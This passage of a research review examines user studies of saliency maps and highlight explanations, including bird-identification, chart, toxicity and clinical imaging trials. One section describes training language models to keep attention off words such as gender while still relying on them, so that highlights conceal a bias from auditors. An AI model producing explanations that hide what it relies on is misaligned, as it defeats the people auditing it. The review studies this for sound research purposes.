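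An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. A sentence was incorrect if it mentioned a feature that species doesn't have, such as a grey head. A set of three photographs was incorrect if at least two showed other species.

An initial test divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Without help, the non-experts identified only 6% to 8% of the birds, so almost all of their success came from copying the AI. With correct explanations, whether sentences or photographs, they were right 49% of the time, close to the AI's 50%. With incorrect explanations, this fell to 43% for sentences and 37% for photographs. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, mismatched photographs made them less likely to switch to its answer.

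When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs explaining the AI's answer didn't match it, but only 29% of the time if they did. Three photographs of the same wrong species looked like strong support for the AI's answer. Morrison and colleagues conclude that correct explanations, meaning those that matched the AI's answer, misled the experts.

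The mismatched sets were also true to the model, because the researchers retrieved all the photographs by comparing the same image features. Those sets showed that the system's features placed the bird among several other species, which is a fair warning that the answer might be wrong. Whether an explanation fits the answer is separate from whether it is faithful to the model, and people seem to respond mainly to the fit. This experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about faithfulness.

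### Faithfulness scores as a forecast of human performance

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six attribution methods on the scores that researchers normally use to choose between them, which none of these experiments did. The participants were 1,150 crowdsourcing workers. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. About 30 people saw each kind of map for each of three tasks.

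In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, which few people can do. In the third, the classifier often confused kit foxes and red foxes. One group in each task saw an empty explanation, a map of the visually conspicuous parts of the image made without the model. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups.

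| Maps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Empty (conspicuous parts) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

In the first two tasks, several real maps significantly improved people's predictions and the empty map did not. This is good evidence that a map has to contain information about the model to help people understand it. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak because the empty map did slightly worse than no map in two tasks and slightly better in the third.

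The researchers scored each map's faithfulness by removing its top-ranked pixels. These scores did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, the relation was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores.

This is consistent with the finding that true maps beat empty ones. All six methods got their maps from the model, so their faithfulness may have differed too little to matter, just as 85% and 100% overlap were hard to tell apart in the chart experiment. The maps also differed in appearance. Grad-CAM's soft blobs are easy to read when the cause is a snowy background, while plain gradients give fine speckles that may suit the veins and edges of a leaf. Six methods per task are too few to separate the effects of faithfulness and appearance.

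No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to how similar the highlighted parts of the two species looked. A map that marks the ears in both doesn't show which ear shape the classifier associates with which fox. The participants who stayed near chance with perfectly highlighted charts faced the same difficulty, because the colour showed only where the cause was and they had to work out the rest.

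Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found that automatic scores correlated poorly with human performance, this time on a decision task in which people classified everyday images and dog breeds with an AI's help. Attribution maps helped no more than the nearest training examples did, and on dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the AI alone. Baer and colleagues point out that participants often succeeded even when the maps marked the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise what was in the picture.

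### Highlights that conceal the cause

Unfaithful highlights can do the most damage when someone is looking for a forbidden cue. Many language models calculate attention weights, which control how much each word contributes at a given step, and it is tempting to display these weights as highlights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep the weights off chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

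penalty = −λ × log(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention is on those words and 0.01 when 1% is. Accuracy hardly fell with the penalty. The model can still use information from the forbidden words with little attention on them, because the internal representations of neighbouring words also contain some of that information.

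In one study with people, a model relied on gender, but altered highlights led participants to believe that it didn't. The highlights hid the fault that an auditor would most want to find. Knowing English didn't help participants detect it, because the text itself doesn't show which words a model used.

Highlights can mislead readers even when nobody intends them to. For a test in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, which is possible only if it used the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of its attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Someone reading highlights based on this attention would have had almost no chance of discovering the rule.

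### Why the results differ

Baer and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little effect of faithfulness because people could do the tasks without the explanation. People can recognise an everyday object in a photograph even if the highlight is in the wrong place. But someone who doesn't know what to look for in an abstract chart depends on the highlight, so they make mistakes when it is wrong.

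*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of people to predict the answers of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they were given only the task and the names of the categories. They must therefore have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Explanations added little to these scores, except where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

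Familiarity doesn't explain everything, though. Real maps improved people's predictions more for huskies and wolves, which are familiar animals, than for leaves. This was probably because the classifier used the background, which people didn't expect. Knowing about dogs didn't help them predict its answers, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The model whose use of gender was concealed is a similar case. These cases suggest that highlights need to be true wherever the model departs from what people expect, even when the material is familiar.

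The studies also measured different things. Those by Lai and Tan and by Morrison and colleagues recorded people's final decisions. A false highlight can make those decisions more accurate by leading people to defer to a good model. The studies by Baer and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues had people predict the AI's output, so participants had no AI answer to defer to.

### Separating the explanations

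An experiment could test these accounts against each other with simulated classifiers and composite photographs. Each photograph would show a bird against a background with a faint texture in one small patch. Half the participants would see ducks and owls, and the other half would see two species of warbler that few people can tell apart. The simulated AI would decide either from the bird's head or from the texture, and the texture would match the species only half the time. Both the head and the patch would appear at random positions so that the highlight's location didn't reveal the answer.

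Within each of these four combinations, separate groups would see no highlight, a highlight in a random place, one that overlapped the true cause by 85%, or one that overlapped it completely. Everyone would predict the AI's answers, as in the chart experiment. In a second part, they would see the AI's answers and judge whether those answers were right about the bird.

If the effect of highlight quality depends on how familiar people are with the birds, quality should affect predictions for warblers but not for ducks and owls, whichever cue the AI uses. If it depends on whether the AI does what people expect, quality should matter for all the birds when the AI uses the texture, but little for ducks and owls when it uses the head. Comparison with the groups without highlights would show whether random marks mislead people or only fail to help. In the second part, people's accuracy when the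 AI is wrong would show whether true highlights help them catch errors or, as with the hotel reviews, only make them more willing to agree with the AI.

Comparing 85% with 100% highlights requires larger groups than the 51 people Baer and colleagues had in each. If the true difference is the 6.6 points they observed, and scores vary as much as theirs did, each group needs about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, or roughly 2,100 people across the 16 groups. A smaller study could leave out the warblers and the 85% highlights, and compare true highlights, random highlights and no highlights on familiar birds. Six groups would be enough to test whether people who know the birds still need highlights that are true to the model.

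## Whether the task and the reader's expertise decide the effect

People in the chart experiment judged the AI by predicting its answers, while people in the hotel-review experiment judged the reviews themselves, with the AI as an adviser. The same highlight can help with one task and not the other. If a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and the heatmap highlights the collarbone, an auditor learns that the classifier is relying on the wrong part of the image, but a doctor learns nothing about the patient's lungs.

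The effect of highlighting may also depend on how much readers know about the material. Quiz experts gained more than novices from highlights and passages together, so results from crowdworkers may not apply to doctors.

### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. The review included studies that showed people saliency maps from a real neural network used for image classification or a similar task, compared the maps with an alternative, and measured how well people performed a task. Müller excluded studies that used text, video, data charts or simulated highlights, and studies that only asked for opinions. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

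In 47 of the studies, some people saw the AI's output without an explanation or worked without one. The study counts below are calculated from Müller's percentages.

| Effect of saliency maps | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can find that maps help in one condition and hurt in another. The table also counts a tiny benefit the same as a large one, so it can't show whether maps help on balance. The comparison between tasks is more informative.

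### Judging the AI and judging the image

People judged the AI in 37 of the 68 studies, the image in 27, and both in four. Müller found that the effect of the maps depended on the task and on whether the AI was right.

| Task | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI | Mostly no help, or harm | Often helped |
| Judging the image | Sometimes helped | No help, or harm |

When people judged the AI, maps helped most consistently with finding faults. In two studies, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not fully reject the biased one. Maps did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes, such as kit foxes and red foxes.

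When people judged images, maps highlighting the important regions rarely helped, whether the task was easy or hard. They did not improve laypeople's estimates of age from faces or experts' classification of sonar images of mines. Maps were more useful for teaching, as learners who saw them as feedback during training later classified new images more accurately.

Müller's explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image the AI relied on, but not how it used them. If a classifier relies on a caption in the corner of a photograph, people can spot the fault from the location alone. But someone guessing a person's age already knows to look at the wrinkles, and needs to know how to judge age from them.

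The effect of the AI's accuracy fits this account. When people predict the AI's answer, a map can correct belief projection, the expectation that the AI will agree with them, by showing that it used different parts of the image than they did. When people judge the image themselves, a map from a correct AI can direct them to the right features, while a map from a mistaken AI may direct them away from those features.

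But the results in both rows of the table could arise if people became generally more likely to doubt or accept the AI's answers, without getting better at telling which are wrong. Most of the studies measured accuracy, but only 13% recorded how often people agreed with the AI, so the review cannot rule this out.

The evidence for the second row is also thin. Müller supports it with a study of eye doctors and four studies of learning, but in two of the learning studies, people predicted the classifier's answers, which Müller elsewhere counts as judging the AI. The distinction between judging the AI and judging the image is also unclear. Müller counted accepting or rejecting an AI's label in one study as judging the AI, and deciding whether a word matched part of an image in another as judging the image. Müller acknowledges that the two tasks have the same structure.

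### The small role of the attribution method

Just over half of the 68 studies found that performance depended on the explanation method. That figure overstates how much the choice between methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients matters, because it includes comparisons with other kinds of explanation, such as examples. Nearly 80% of the studies varied the method, so there were also many chances to find a difference.

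Müller compared results across studies and found that the choice of attribution method had little effect, and that even badly distorted maps usually did not lower performance. There were exceptions, such as a task in which people had to report whether a classifier had relied on an artifact. Grad-CAM helped them, but people given Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

The quality of a map can hardly matter in a task that doesn't depend on where the highlights fall. In a study of visual quality control with simulated explanations, people had to find a target, and misplaced highlights made them perform worse than with no explanation. The review excluded simulated explanations, so it left out some of the experiments best suited to detecting an effect of quality. Its finding about attribution methods is therefore good evidence about the tasks researchers have tended to choose, but weaker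 evidence that accuracy doesn't matter when people depend on the highlights.

### Toxic comments and other text

Müller's account might not apply to text, because a highlighted word shows both where the evidence is and what it is. For example, a highlighted insult needs less interpretation than a highlighted patch of a photograph.

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested feature attributions on social media posts. Participants, advised by an unreliable model, predicted whether people would generally consider a post toxic. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often participants agreed with the model, but they reduced the mental effort of the task and somewhat changed which errors people made.

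Moderators could miss more toxic posts and wrongly condemn fewer harmless ones without any change in accuracy, but the shift that Carton and colleagues found was modest.

Their result matches Müller's for images in that highlights did not improve judgments of the case. It gives less support to the view that highlights persuade, because agreement with the model did not rise significantly. People who read abuse all day also benefit if they can reach the same accuracy with less effort, provided the new mix of errors is no worse than the old one.

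In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), people had to understand a classifier well enough to lower its confidence by editing texts. They edited first with highlights and then, in the test, without them. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, people who had seen the weights did better than people who had seen no explanation. For a classifier based on BERT, highlights from popular methods did not help.

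People could manipulate the BERT classifier after seeing word weights from a simple model trained to imitate it. Those weights describe a word's effect across many texts, whereas an ordinary highlight shows only what mattered in one. Highlights on individual texts may therefore be a poor way to teach people how a complicated model behaves, even though this task was about the AI, as were the tasks in which Müller found most of the benefits.

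Moderators may benefit more from an explanation of what a post means than from highlighted words. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people short written accounts of the social bias that a post implied. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, accounts written by GPT-3.5 improved performance by 2.4%, and those written by experts improved it by 7.2%. The quality of the accounts mattered, as expected when their content is relevant to the decision. The experiment did not test highlighted words, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation helps more.

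### Eye doctors with heatmaps

Domain experts might use highlights better than laypeople because they know what the marked region should look like. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, studied ten ophthalmologists who graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors read 1,796 photographs of the retina from 1,612 patients, either without a model's help, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap.

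The next table covers doctors' decisions about whether the disease was moderate or worse. The last two columns are calculated from the average rates. A higher *c* here means doctors were more reluctant to diagnose moderate or worse disease.

| Help | Patients with moderate or worse disease identified | Other patients correctly identified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% | 2.65 | 0.50 |
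| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% | 2.91 | 0.31 |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 2.91 | 0.24 |

The model's grades helped the doctors tell the two groups apart, while the heatmaps seem only to have made them slightly more likely to diagnose disease. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the accuracy of the exact grades shows the same tendency. Grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate on patients with the disease (p < 0.001) and less accurate on patients without it (p = 0.006).

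An earlier summary of the experiment, by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), covers nine doctors and reports more favourable results for patients with the disease. Working alone, the doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time. This rose to 56.9% when they saw the model's grades and 61.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The model alone scored 57.5%. Heatmaps helped when the model was uncertain, when the image was poor, and when advanced disease had features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. Müller's account implies that knowing where to look matters most in such cases.

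Doctors took 10 to 30 seconds longer per image with help (Nale, 2018). Grading time fell during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the delay.

Expertise affected whether doctors became more accurate than the model. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model when working alone and matched it with help, while retina specialists began to exceed it. The comparison involves five generalists and four specialists and combines both kinds of help, so it shows little about who benefits from heatmaps.

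### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let doctors notice when a model's reasoning is unsound. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a trial, which the University of Michigan described in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

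The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then six with it. In three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One of these models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps for the age-biased model marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

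| AI | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% range from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. This range rules out heatmaps fully undoing the harm from the biased model, but they may have undone more than half of it or made it worse.

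This result fits poorly with a simple version of Müller's pattern, because the fault was visible in where the highlights fell, and maps have helped laypeople most with faults of that kind. But the laypeople were deciding whether to recommend the AI, while the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. The clinicians may not have been looking for faults in the model, or may not have understood what a patch of colour over a bone implied. Even a clinician who spotted the bias would still have had to make the diagnosis, and ignoring the AI would only have brought accuracy back to about 73%.

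### Marked X-rays and comparison images

In 2022, researchers based mainly at Johns Hopkins University ran another randomised study that compared highlights with an example-based explanation. Its 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

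Half of the physicians saw boxes on the patient's X-ray around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to resemble the output of a good AI system.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison image | Time with boxes | Time with comparison image |
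|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right, and physicians spent less time considering the advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was very poor with both explanations and did not differ significantly between them. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study had little power to detect a difference.

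When the advice was correct, about half of the advantage of showing boxes came from two of the eight cases. Without those two, the gap shrinks from 7.5 to 3.7 percentage points. With boxes, physicians recognised a rib fracture 64% of the time instead of 46%, and a hiatus hernia 97% of the time instead of 80%. A rib fracture is small and easy to overlook, so marking its location should help.

Physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, which suggests that few used the boxes to check it. "Simple trust", a measure of how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice, was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. But the measure divides agreement by time, so it rises when people agree equally often but faster. Since accuracy on wrong advice was similar with both explanations, much of the extra trust in wrong advice may reflect faster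 agreement.

Every group in the study received an explanation, so the results can't show whether the boxes increased overreliance or whether physicians would have followed the wrong advice anyway. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations in medical imaging, does find that correct explanations led people to agree with wrong advice, as matching photographs did with the bird experts. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both correct or both wrong.

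### Novices and experts in the same study

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without marks on the image. The advice was always correct. The 222 physicians, who were either radiologists or doctors in internal and emergency medicine, each reviewed eight chest X-rays, and the researchers analysed six of these cases.

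Marks raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.41% (p = 0.120). The title reflects that only the first gain was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the gains differed. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the difference of about 2.3 points has a standard error of about 3.5, and the radiologists may have benefited just as much.

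On the hardest X-ray, the marks appeared to help radiologists substantially too. This suggests that how hard a case is for a particular reader matters more than the reader's profession. The advice was never wrong, so a reader who accepted all of it would have scored perfectly, and the study can't show whether novices or experts were easier to mislead.

In the comparison of boxes with typical X-rays, the effect of expertise depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. However, the researchers drew more precise boxes and chose clearer comparison images for high-confidence advice, so the result could reflect the quality of the explanations as well as the stated confidence. It is also an interaction among three factors, which is harder to estimate reliably than a simple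 difference.

Müller found only one study that examined subject-matter expertise. In that study, more expert radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps, while less expert ones benefited from ordinary heat colours rather than colours that stood for "fracture" and "no fracture". In ordinary image classification, AI experts did not clearly gain more from maps than laypeople did.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) compared ten lung cancer specialists with ten other physicians, using tables of clinical data rather than images. The physicians predicted whether patients' disease would come under control. With a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, the specialists identified 83% of the patients whose disease did, up from 68%, and the other physicians identified 90%, up from 77%. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but they received the prediction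 and the explanation together, so the SHAP values may have contributed nothing.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The most encouraging new result comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on patients with and without the disease. With the explanations, accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

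The study's 2024 predecessor, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain from explanations among 116 clinicians (p = 0.34). The AI's predictions alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The newer result may reflect a real improvement, but one significant result after a null one is not yet firm evidence that explanations help.

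A less favourable systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), finds that clinicians generally like heatmaps but that the most rigorous studies show little benefit. In one of those studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. When they changed a decision because of the map, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

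A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), included 13 studies of how explanations affected clinical performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In clinical genetics, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) found that AI support, with or without saliency maps, had limited effect on diagnosis from facial photographs, although clinicians considered it useful.

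Where these trials and Jabbour's measured the effect of explanations separately from that of predictions, and the AI was not deliberately biased, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The new evidence supports Müller's conclusion that highlights do little for people judging a case, though they may help slightly.

Interviews with radiologists suggest why the benefit is limited. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used an AI to judge a cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. One type of explanation showed them where the AI had found its evidence, which helped them find errors by checking individual lesions, but it did not let them evaluate how the AI had used those lesions to decide the stage.

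### Separating the task from the reader

None of these studies had both experts and novices do both tasks, judging the AI and judging the case, with the same images. A study could do this with radiologists and other physicians, using the same chest X-rays, model and heatmaps for both groups. Half of each group would predict the model's diagnosis, and the other half would diagnose the patient. Within each half, only some would see the heatmaps.

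The model should make some errors because it relies on a cue outside the lungs, such as signs of age in the bones, and others because it confuses two diseases that look alike in the same part of the lung. If Müller's account is right, heatmaps should help both radiologists and other physicians predict the first kind of error but not the second. If expertise decides the effect, the benefit should differ between the two groups whichever task they do.

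Researchers would also need to measure each person's unaided accuracy first, because job titles indicate skill only roughly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, possibly because many of the radiographers had only recently qualified. Someone who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the study should include cases that experts find hard.

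Even then, radiologists differ from other physicians in more than their skill at reading X-rays. A companion experiment could avoid this problem by creating the expertise through training. Researchers would invent two classes of images, train a random half of the participants until they could tell the classes apart, and then give everyone the same tasks with and without heatmaps.

Detecting a difference between groups of readers takes far more people than detecting the benefit itself. Researchers would need more than 4,000 physicians working under similar conditions to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap as small as the one between radiologists and other physicians in the study by Gaube and colleagues. For the companion experiment, researchers could recruit that many people online.
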